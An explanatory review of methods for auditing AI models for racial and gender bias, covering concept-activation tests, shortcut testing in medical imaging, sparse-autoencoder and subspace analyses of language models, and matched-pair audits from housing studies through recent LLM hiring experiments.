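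A new set of random examples can change the result even when the model and concept examples stay the same. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a tester may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach different conclusions about whether a concept matters. They illustrate the problem with the concept "female" in a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the concept direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, text and tables showed the same pattern, but the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew.

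They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. Applicant D has a sensitivity of −0.08. If a new random set moved it to +0.02, the TCAV score would jump from 0.5 to 0.75, although the sensitivity had barely changed. If an input's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, however precise it is, so more data would not make the sign consistent.

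More data does help when the true sensitivity is small but not zero, though a great deal may be needed. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) model the estimated sensitivity as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples. If μ is 0.02 and σ is 1, the estimate has the right sign 58 percent of the time with 100 examples and 98 percent of the time with 10,000.

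Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the TCAV scores from many runs, each with a modest number of random examples. The variance of the average then falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues instead replace each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

vote = Φ(α × S(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and α controls how steeply it rises. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score. One of the settings they recommend divides each sensitivity by its standard error. The vote is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior reason to expect either sign.

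If each loan applicant's sensitivity has a standard error of 0.2, the votes change from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to 0.08, 0.97, 0.76 and 0.34, which average 0.54. If D's sensitivity then rises from −0.08 to +0.02, that average rises only to 0.59, while the ordinary score rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

This makes the score more stable. For an input whose true sensitivity is zero, this setting reduces the variance of the vote from 1/4 to 1/12, though more data doesn't reduce it further. The score still doesn't measure the size of an effect, because with enough data even a tiny positive sensitivity receives a vote close to 1.

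Schnoor and colleagues also disagree with the advice to split the examples among many runs, and recommend using all of them to estimate one direction. Under their model, a gentler α gives the same expected score as averaging many runs, with no greater variance. Their experiments used photographs of birds, so it is not yet known how much this would improve a test for race or gender.

### What does the direction represent?

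A stable score is useful only if the direction represents the concept the tester intended. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with computer-generated images of coloured shapes, where they controlled which features determined the right answer. In one network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Linear classifiers could identify shapes with more than 93 percent accuracy at each layer, so the network encoded the concept at both layers.

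In 23 percent of the researchers' tests on shapes and 14 percent of those on ordinary photographs, at least a quarter of the layers showed a positive influence while the rest showed a negative one, or the reverse. The researchers suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. They also proved that directions at two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the calculation between the layers has a special form, which real networks are unlikely to have.

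They recommend testing several layers and drawing no firm conclusion when the results conflict. They followed this advice when testing a network that detects skin cancer. Some of its training images showed a ruler beside the lesion. The ruler appeared to increase the prediction of cancer at one layer and decrease it at another, so an auditor who tested only one layer could have reported either result.

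A direction can also mix several concepts, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. In one set of training images, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. A network trained on these images to recognise striped triangles of any colour found all 2,374 in the test images, so it probably did not need to use colour. But "red" still had a high TCAV score, because its direction was similar to the direction for "triangle".

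Income could have the same effect in a test for race. Suppose one activation in the lending model tracks income, another tracks race, and the approval score is 2 times the first plus 0 times the second. The gradient is then (2, 0) for everyone. If the Black applicants among the examples have lower incomes than the White applicants, the arrow from the White average to the Black average might be (−0.6, 0.8). Every applicant's sensitivity is then 2 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −1.2, and the TCAV score is 0. The model uses only income, but this result makes it look as if being Black would lower every applicant's approval score.

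The auditor could avoid this by choosing Black and White applicants with the same incomes. The direction would become (0, 1) and every sensitivity would be zero. The TCAV score would still be 0 because the formula counts only positive sensitivities, so the auditor would have to look at the sensitivities themselves to see the difference.

The result also depends on how the tester calculates the direction. *Navigating Neural Space (2022)* found that directions from a linear classifier pick up noise, which distorts the TCAV score. It proposes using a direction that follows the pattern of activations associated with the concept. With two labelled groups, this is the difference between their average activations. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this method gave the most stable direction for a given amount of computing. But the difference between averages includes everything that differs between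 the groups, so well-matched examples become more important.

Poorly chosen examples can affect the result in less obvious ways. Tong and Kagal found that their pictures of men and women showed mostly White people, so their gender concept partly measured race. In the skin cancer study, the directions for regular and irregular blood vessels were more similar to each other than to most other concepts, though they should have been opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both directions used the same comparison images. A dishonest tester may also be able to influence the result through the choice of examples, and *Concept activation vectors (2025)* presents an attack designed to manipulate TCAV.

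Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the directions for related concepts before trusting a score. If the direction for "Black" were close to the direction for "low income", the test could not separate the two concepts. With text, the auditor can write the examples instead of collecting them, as Nejadgholi and colleagues did, so that only the relevant words differ.

Labroo and colleagues tried to separate mixed concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. This made the concepts easier to identify but weakened their measured effect. For Dutch speakers in the transcript model, the value rose from 0.52 to 0.92, which is close to no effect. The researchers concluded that the sparse features did not improve the measurement of bias. Matching the examples is still a more direct way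 to separate concepts, but an auditor can match applicants only on characteristics that the bank has recorded.

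## Does finding race or gender inside a model show that the model uses it?

Researchers have tested this on networks that read medical images by comparing how strongly a network encodes a patient's characteristics with how unevenly it performs across patient groups. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays. They focused on age because it has real links to disease, which makes it hard to tell legitimate use of it from harmful use.

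To measure encoding, the researchers froze each trained network and fitted a simple predictor to estimate the patient's age from the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. For ordinary networks, the predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years when guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age.

They also measured how quickly each network's error rates changed with age. They fitted one curve to the share of patients with effusion whom the network correctly flagged, and another to the share of patients without effusion whom it wrongly flagged. If s is the average steepness of the two curves, performance changes by about e^(10s) − 1 per decade of age. For example, if s is 0.0384, the change is e^0.384 − 1, or 47 percent.

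In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than the others. Brown and colleagues removed some images to create a biased training set, in which the difference was 11.2 years, and a balanced one, in which the ages roughly matched. They compared networks trained on the two sets that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6 percent per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and 47 percent in those trained on biased data. An auditor who measured only how well the networks encoded age would have missed this difference.

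Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) seem to contradict this in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained X-ray networks with many different settings and compared how strongly each network encoded age, race and sex with the size of its gap in missed diagnoses between groups. Networks with stronger encoding tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks judging whether an X-ray was free of disease, 0.71 for race in networks detecting effusion, and 0.59 for sex in networks detecting a collapsed lung.

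Both results can hold because Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same images, while the 1.6 and 47 percent figures come from different training sets. Suppose a network's gap equals its encoding strength times a number that depends on how useful age was for predicting disease in the training data. If that number is 0.5, networks with encoding strengths of 2, 4 and 6 have gaps of 1, 2 and 3, a perfect correlation. If the number is 0, all three gaps are 0. A network with an encoding strength of 4 can therefore have a gap of 2 or no gap, depending on its training data.

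The results within each of Brown and colleagues' training sets fit this explanation. Stronger encoding correlated with more unfairness in the biased set (0.67), more weakly in the original set (0.22), and not significantly in the balanced set. An auditor usually has one finished model and no similar models to compare it with, so a measurement of encoding is hard to interpret. Even Yang and colleagues' correlations don't establish a cause, since a training setting that strengthens encoding could also widen the gap for some other reason.

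### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing how strongly the network encoded age during training. They added a second output that predicts age from the same layers as the diagnosis. Training normally adjusts those layers to reduce the errors of both outputs, but they multiplied the age output's adjustments by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes age easier to read from the activations, a negative factor reverses the adjustments and makes age harder to read, and zero gives an ordinary diagnostic network.

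They trained 125 networks, using 25 factors with five random starting points each, and checked whether fairness changed steadily as the encoding changed. If it does, they conclude that this way of training produces a shortcut, meaning that the network uses age in a way that makes it less fair without making it much more accurate. If fairness doesn't change, the encoding is probably incidental.

When the same test was applied to race in networks that detected an enlarged heart, the networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.47). Some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary ones without being less accurate. This is much better evidence of a harmful use of race than a successful probe is.

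The result was different for a network that identified skin conditions. Changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on fairness, although other evidence pointed to a shortcut. Acne patients in its training data were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the network saw too few older patients with acne. However, the correlation between age encoding and fairness was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the two results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them.

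Shortcut testing evaluates a way of training a model rather than one finished model, and it doesn't measure the size of the shortcut's effect. It also measures error rates for whole groups, so it could miss a network that relies on age for individual patients but has equal error rates across groups. The tester has to train the model many times, so a bank that buys a finished model from a supplier can't use the method.

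Encoding may still be a useful warning. Yang and colleagues found that standard methods for removing shortcuts could close the gaps between groups at the hospital that supplied the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, networks that were fairer at the first hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. The networks that encoded less about patients' demographics were often the fairest at other hospitals. A developer choosing between models might therefore prefer the one with weaker encoding, even if no test has shown that either relies on race.

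### Can concept methods recover effects that are already known?

TCAV and similar methods try to measure a concept's influence as well as its presence. Researchers can test them on models built to behave in a known way. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using networks that estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They added an irrelevant signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, they put the hospital tag on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

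The researchers confirmed that each network relied on its signal by adding the signal to new images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as defective if it reassigned more than 85 percent of those images to the class with the planted signal, and as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10 percent for every combination of signal and class.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur even when they did the same. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores for defective and normal networks were too similar to tell the two apart. TCAV did not raise false alarms about normal networks, unlike methods that highlight important pixels.

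The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw a defective classifier's predictions without any explanation gave it a median rating of 4. Those who saw TCAV scores but got no warning about possible irrelevant signals gave it a 3. Only those who got both the scores and the warning clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

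An auditor who suspects race already knows to test for it. The failure with blur is more worrying, because race in an X-ray may resemble a blur more than a tag. Gichoya and colleagues could detect race from almost any part of the image but could not find a visible feature that carried it. An auditor also won't test for a proxy they haven't thought of.

*CEBaB* provides a similar check for text, with real edits instead of planted signals. Paid workers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change only one thing, such as the quality of the food. With the edited versions, the collection has 15,089 texts. *CEBaB* trained language models to predict a review's star rating and recorded how each edit changed the prediction. In one model, BERT, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, compared with 0.75 for the same change in noise level. *CEBaB* then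 tested how closely each explanation method could estimate these changes without seeing the edited review.

Most of the methods, including TCAV, did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline finds a different review that has the qualities the edited one would have, such as good food and slow service, and takes the difference between the model's predictions for that review and the original. One erasure method matched the baseline at estimating the direction of the changes. This method repeatedly trains a classifier to detect the concept and removes the direction that the classifier uses.

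The comparison was somewhat unfair to TCAV because the baseline used information about whether the food had become better or worse, and TCAV did not. Both studies also date from 2022 and used much smaller networks than today's language models. But the researchers tested TCAV against effects they had measured separately, which Kim and colleagues did not do for gender and race.

### Searching for race among thousands of features

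Newer studies often use sparse autoencoders, as Labroo and colleagues did in their study of speaking tests. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a larger set of features. A tester can read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and may discover associations nobody thought to test for.

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) gave hospital discharge summaries for Black and White patients to two Gemma-2 language models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They searched about 16,000 features in each model for those that best predicted the patient's race. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries stated the patient's race. The best single feature predicted it with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

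The feature responded strongly to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. This is evidence that the model encodes a stereotyped association, but not yet that the model uses it.

To test whether the feature could affect decisions, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

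The models also had to explain their answers, and none of the explanations after steering mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer from no to yes and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

Those large increases probably overstate the effect of a patient's actual race. Ahsan and Wallace tried a range of steering strengths on 100 other accounts and chose the one that produced the most "yes" answers relative to perplexity, a measure that rises when the text becomes garbled. Because they chose the strength partly for the size of its effect and did not require it to stay within the normal range, the result does not show that the model relies on race.

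The researchers came closer to testing reliance with more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's history whether the patient was at risk of a particular condition. They added either "African-American" or "white" to otherwise identical notes and measured the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". For the three conditions, "African-American" raised that difference by 0.15 to 0.51 more than "white" did. If the two answers had been equally likely, that would raise the chance of "yes" to between 54 and 62 percent. In a separate test, the larger model leaned less towards giving pain medication to Black patients. All of these differences were statistically significant, so the models relied on stated race.

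Ahsan and Wallace erased all the features they had linked to race by setting them to zero, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The difference between Black and White patients stayed the same in three of the five tests and shrank by only 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. An auditor who had run only this erasure test might have concluded that race hardly mattered.

The same kind of erasure worked well on a simpler task. When the smaller model generated fictional patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88 percent of them were Black, and erasing one feature cut that to 46 percent. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few features for simple tasks, but spread out and mixed with medical concepts when the model processes a real note.

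Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found another reason erasing the obvious features can fail. They asked the larger Gemma-2 model to match names with races, which tests whether it recognises racial associations, and to match occupations with races, which tests for stereotypes. In each layer, they then selected the 100 features most strongly correlated with a demographic group and, separately, the 100 with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer.

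Erasing the features that most affected the answers to the name task reduced racial stereotyping of occupations by 34.2 percent and lowered accuracy on names by only 2.1 percent. Erasing the features that correlated with race in the occupation task lowered accuracy on names by 14.5 percent and hardly reduced stereotyping. Most of the features that affected the answers responded to formal, technical or academic language rather than to explicit references to a group. Shan and Mueller interpret these features as proxies for stereotypes about competence.

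The features that best reveal race may therefore not be the ones that produce a biased answer, so a tester who ranks features by how well they predict race may erase the wrong ones. Shan and Mueller measured stereotyping by how far the model was from assigning each occupation equally often to every race. That task is quite different from deciding on an applicant, so their explanation of what the features mean would need to be tested on such decisions.

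### Bias without a clear signal for race

Failing to find race inside a model does not prove that the model is fair, either. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the language model Llama 3 before and after alignment, the additional training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The 70-billion-parameter model agreed with racist statements, such as one linking Black people to weapons, about half of the time before alignment and 8 percent of the time afterwards.

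The researchers also gave the models an indirect test adapted from psychology. They asked the models to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A model choosing at random would pair "black" with the negative word 50 percent of the time. The original model did so 64.1 percent of the time and the aligned model 91.4 percent.

Sun and colleagues looked for an explanation in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing task into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model pushed the answer towards colour, about as strongly as when the source text was explicitly about colours. Those from the original model pushed it slightly towards race. The researchers think that the aligned model's safety training takes effect only when the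 model represents race, and that the model didn't represent race when the words were ambiguous.

They tested this by inserting activations from a phrase in which "black" and "white" clearly referred to race. Biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Additional training that taught the model to interpret the words as races reduced them to 42.4 percent. Here, a stronger internal signal for race made the answers less biased, so an auditor who ranked models by how little they encode race could have preferred the more biased one.

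It is less clear whether the pairings show bias against Black people. If the model represents "black" as a colour, it may be repeating an association between darkness and danger rather than one about race. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model made the biased pairing only 38.5 percent of the time, below chance. The study therefore shows that a model can produce offensive associations without a clear internal signal for race, but it does not show that the model would treat Black applicants worse.

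### Does a signal for race carry over to other tasks?

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tests whether a model's internal signal for race can be found once and then monitored everywhere, as a bank might hope. The study used imaginary applicants for university places and jobs, whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. In one test, Gemma 2B admitted 62 percent of applicants with White names and 50 percent of equally qualified applicants with Black names.

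They searched for a subspace, which is a set of directions instead of a single one, that carried the effect of the name. The computer tries a subspace, takes the part of one applicant's activations that lies in it, and inserts that part into the activations of another applicant:

h′ = h(target) − P·h(target) + P·h(source),

where h is a list of activations and P keeps only the part in the subspace. It then compares the decision with the one the model gives when the target's application carries the source's name, and adjusts the subspace until the two decisions agree as often as possible. For admissions, the decisions agreed in up to 85 percent of new cases.

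This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the researchers found the subspace by its effect on decisions and checked it against actual changes of name. They also used the subspace to reduce bias, which they measured by how much decisions varied across the four races for each qualification profile, on a scale from 0 to 50. Giving every applicant the same average values in the subspace reduced Gemma's score for admissions from 13.54 to 5.75, while the overall admission rate rose by 5 percentage points.

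The subspace was less reliable outside the setting where they had found it. They used it in three new settings:

- When they applied the subspace for admissions to hiring decisions, the bias score fell from 7.28 to 2.67. Removing a random set of directions reduced it to 3.95, however, so only part of the improvement depended on having found race.
- When they presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, the intervention cut the admission rate from about 41 to 4 percent. The bias score fell only because the model now rejected nearly everyone.
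- When the application stated the applicant's race, the score fell from 22.32 to 4.83. Averaging all of the activations in the layer, and not only those in the subspace, worked about as well.

The results were even weaker for another model, LLaMA 3.2. An auditor who finds no effect from a race direction may therefore have tested a direction that belongs to a different task or layout. Finding a new direction for each type of decision avoids this, but it requires examples from every setting where the bank uses the model.

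### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that searching for directions that change the output can find one that appears to carry a concept even though the model normally doesn't use that direction. One part of the direction varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output. The other part could affect the output but stays almost constant for normal inputs.

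Suppose a layer in a lending model, adapted from their example, has three activations. The first is 1 for Black applicants and −1 for White applicants, the second is always 0, and the third is the applicant's ability to repay. The score is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Race has no effect on the score because it appears only in the first activation, which is multiplied by 0.

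Now suppose that a tester copies a White applicant's position into a Black applicant's activations, along a direction that points equally towards the first two activations. The applicants differ by 2 in the first activation and by 0 in the second. Copying the position splits that difference between the two, so each activation falls by 1:

| | First | Second | Third | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
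| Black applicant | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| White applicant | −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Black applicant after the change | 0 | −1 | 5 | 3 |

The change set the second activation to −1, a value that no real applicant produces, so the resulting drop of 2 in the score may not be evidence that the model relies on race.

A direction calculated from group averages avoids this problem. The average Black and White applicants differ only in the first activation, so steering along that difference leaves the score at 5. The risk is greatest when a computer searches for whatever direction changes the decision, as in Nguyen and Tan's method.

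Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. They searched one block of the network and found a direction that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Copying activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. Yet copying all of the block's activations, which include that direction, did not reduce the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect later calculations, its effect fell to 13.5 percent.

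They also found a direction in the residual stream (the running total to which every block of the network adds its results) that passed this check. It made the model prefer the wrong name on average, and most of this effect remained after they removed the direction's inactive part. They consider searches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring for Nguyen and Tan's results because Nguyen and Tan found their subspaces there.

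The word "illusion" is open to argument, and their paper drew a response, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their smallest example the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial, because describing the same network with different axes swaps the two. They argue that this does not apply to real models, where the axes would have to combine separate parts of the network.

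A simpler check for a claim about race doesn't depend on how anyone describes the activations. In the lending example, the tester could change the applicant's race on the application and run the model again, and the score would still be 5.

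## How does a matched-pair audit work, and what has it found in language models?

*What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces the matched-pair audit to the 1950s, when scholars and community groups first used it to compare how housing agents treated Black and White home-seekers.

### From housing testers to résumés

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) reports the first national study, commissioned by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. In May and June 1977, about 300 Black and 300 White testers made 3,264 paired visits to estate agents and rental offices in 40 metropolitan areas. The organisers matched the testers in each pair by sex, age, general appearance, income and family size. The two testers visited the same agent separately, asked for the same kind of housing,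 and recorded what happened without comparing notes.

One pair proves little, because someone else might rent the apartment between the two visits. Such chance events should help Black and White testers equally often, so the researchers compared how often each did better. Rental agents volunteered more apartments to the White tester in 42 percent of the pairs and to the Black tester in 18 percent, a net difference of 24 percentage points. Using a broader index of housing availability, Wienk and colleagues estimated discrimination at 27 percent in rentals and 15 percent in sales. At the rental rate, a Black home-seeker who visited four agents had a 72 percent chance of facing discrimination at least once (1 − 0.73⁴).

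Two testers always differ in ways organisers cannot match, such as manner. They often also know the purpose of the study, which may affect how they behave. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) raised both objections in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* and used written applications instead. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively White ones. They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Jerome, for example, because many people did not recognise it as a Black name.

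Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points equalled the effect of about eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names. For most advertisements, employers called back the two groups equally, usually because they called nobody. They favoured White applicants for 111 advertisements and Black applicants for 46.

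Because each employer received at most four résumés, the experiment could measure discrimination across a labour market but could not show which employers were responsible. Kline, Rose and Walters studied individual companies in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. They aimed for 1,000 applications per company, spread over jobs in different counties. The companies contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with White names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected no more than about one of the 23 to be wrongly flagged.

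A correspondence audit uses written applications or messages instead of human testers. This lets researchers assign race at random, which is impossible with human testers, but it usually records only the first reply. A tester who visits in person can also find out things like whether an estate agent steers Black customers towards particular neighbourhoods. Employers would be suspicious of identical résumés from two different people, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different ones and rely on random assignment to even out the differences. With a language model, an auditor can change only a name, or the word "Black", in an otherwise identical text.

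### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose that an auditor submits 1,000 applications to a hiring model, each once under a White name and once under a Black name:

| | Yes to the Black name | No to the Black name |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes to the White name** | 240 | 60 |
| **No to the White name** | 30 | 670 |

The model accepts 300 applications under the White name and 270 under the Black name, so the gap is 3 percentage points. The 910 pairs with the same answer add nothing to the gap, which depends only on the 90 discordant pairs, where the answers differ:

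gap = (b − c) / n = (60 − 30) / 1,000 = 0.03,

where b is the number of pairs in which only the White name succeeds, c is the number in which only the Black name does, and n is the number of pairs.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether the gap could be due to chance. If neither group had an advantage, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either name, like the toss of a coin. The auditor would then expect about 45 of the 90 to favour the White name. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

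χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10.0.

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.002). Some researchers first subtract 1 from the difference between b and c to make the test slightly more cautious. Here that gives 9.3 and hardly changes the probability.

Suppose the auditor instead ignores the pairing and treats the results as two unrelated samples, with 300 successes out of 1,000 and 270 out of 1,000. The gap is still 3 points, but its standard error rises from 0.9 to 2.0 points. Chance alone would now produce a gap this large about 14 percent of the time, so most researchers would report no significant difference.

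Pairing helps because most of the variation in a hiring model's answers comes from the applications. With unrelated samples, the White group might do better simply because it happened to include stronger applicants. Within a pair, the qualifications are the same, so they cannot cause a difference. If W and B are the answers to the two names, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

Var(W − B) = Var(W) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(W, B) = 0.210 + 0.197 − 2 × 0.159 = 0.089.

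The covariance, Cov(W, B), measures how strongly the two answers vary together. If the applications were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and the variance would be 0.407, so an auditor would need about 4,600 applications in each group to estimate the gap as precisely as 1,000 pairs do.

Pairing is not always worthwhile when the subjects are people. Oh and Yinger note that a landlord who receives two similar emails may realise the emails are part of a test. Some researchers therefore send each landlord only one and use a larger sample to make up for the lost precision. Software auditors have less reason to give up pairing. However, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that auditors can accidentally lose the precision of pairing by using standard fairness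 toolkits, which are not designed for paired data.

McNemar's test does not measure the size of the gap. If the same 90 discordant pairs came from 100,000 applications, the test statistic would still be 10.0, but the gap would be only 0.03 percentage points.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in the gap. If the 90 discordant pairs had split 45 to 45, the gap would be zero, yet changing the name would still have changed 9 percent of the decisions. Similarly, Kline and colleagues found that men and women were equally likely to hear back from employers on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on race should therefore report the number of discordant pairs as well as the gap. That number is hard to interpret by itself, though, because a model may respond to a particular name for reasons unrelated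 to race, or change its answer at random.

### What software changes

An auditor can test a language model's decision about one real applicant by changing the name on that person's file and submitting each version in a separate conversation, so that the first version does not affect the response to the second. An employer who has read an application cannot judge it afresh under another name, so an experiment with employers can only compare averages.

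Software is also fast and cheap to test. Kline and colleagues needed 13 months to send their applications. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) paid $14.68 for 37,440 answers from commercial services. The low cost matters because companies often update their models, and an audit of the old version may not apply to the new one.

Yashwant and colleagues propose using language models to write the test résumés as well, since preparing them by hand is slow. But the model might add gendered wording like that in Leininger and colleagues' study, and a gap between the two résumés could then come from the wording instead of the name. Yashwant and colleagues try to prevent this by first generating a neutral résumé and then instructing the model to add the demographic signal without changing the qualifications, though leaving the rest of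 the text untouched is safer.

An auditor can also measure how often a model's answer changes when the question stays the same. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and many let the user set a number, called a seed, that is meant to fix the random choices. Young and Matthews asked Google's Gemma 3 12B about identical patients with different seeds, and its decision on whether to recommend a strong opioid changed in 17.9 percent of the comparisons. When they kept the same seed and changed the patient's stated race, sex or both from "White man", the decision changed in only 5.7 percent.

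Comparing different patients with different seeds would have given a figure of 19.3 percent, and an auditor who never repeated an identical question might have attributed all of it to race and sex. However, matching the seeds made little difference for half of the 22 model configurations that accepted a seed, including all of those that used extended reasoning before answering.

### Hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) carried out one of the largest paired audits of language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, making 24,024 Black-White pairs. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name. The researchers told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate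 a phone interview. They set the models' randomness to zero.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later did so to a statistically significant extent, and nine of them significantly favoured Black names. Seven of those nine results remained significant after the researchers allowed for having tested 14 models. Six of the models show the range:

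| Model | Release | Yes only to White name | Yes only to Black name | Gap in points (White minus Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

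The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. The two gaps are not equivalent, because the employers contacted about a quarter of all applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo returned a yes for 91 percent. Its rejection rate was roughly 10 percent for applicants with Black names and 8 percent for those with White names.

Neither GPT-oss-120b nor GPT-5.4-mini showed a significant gap, yet GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7 percent. GPT-4o-mini had a clear gap but changed its answer in only 3.8 percent of pairs. A company that looked only at the gap might choose GPT-oss-120b as the fairer model, even though its decisions differed within pairs three times as often. Some of those differences may be noise, since setting the randomness to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Gao and colleagues did not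 repeat identical applications to find out how many.

The pattern for gender was similar. Across 48,048 pairs per model, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models in this test favoured women. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias reversed its direction, but didn't test this explanation. The comparison between generations is also weak because it includes only one model from 2023. Newer releases don't always have smaller gaps, and GLM-5.1 is a counterexample.

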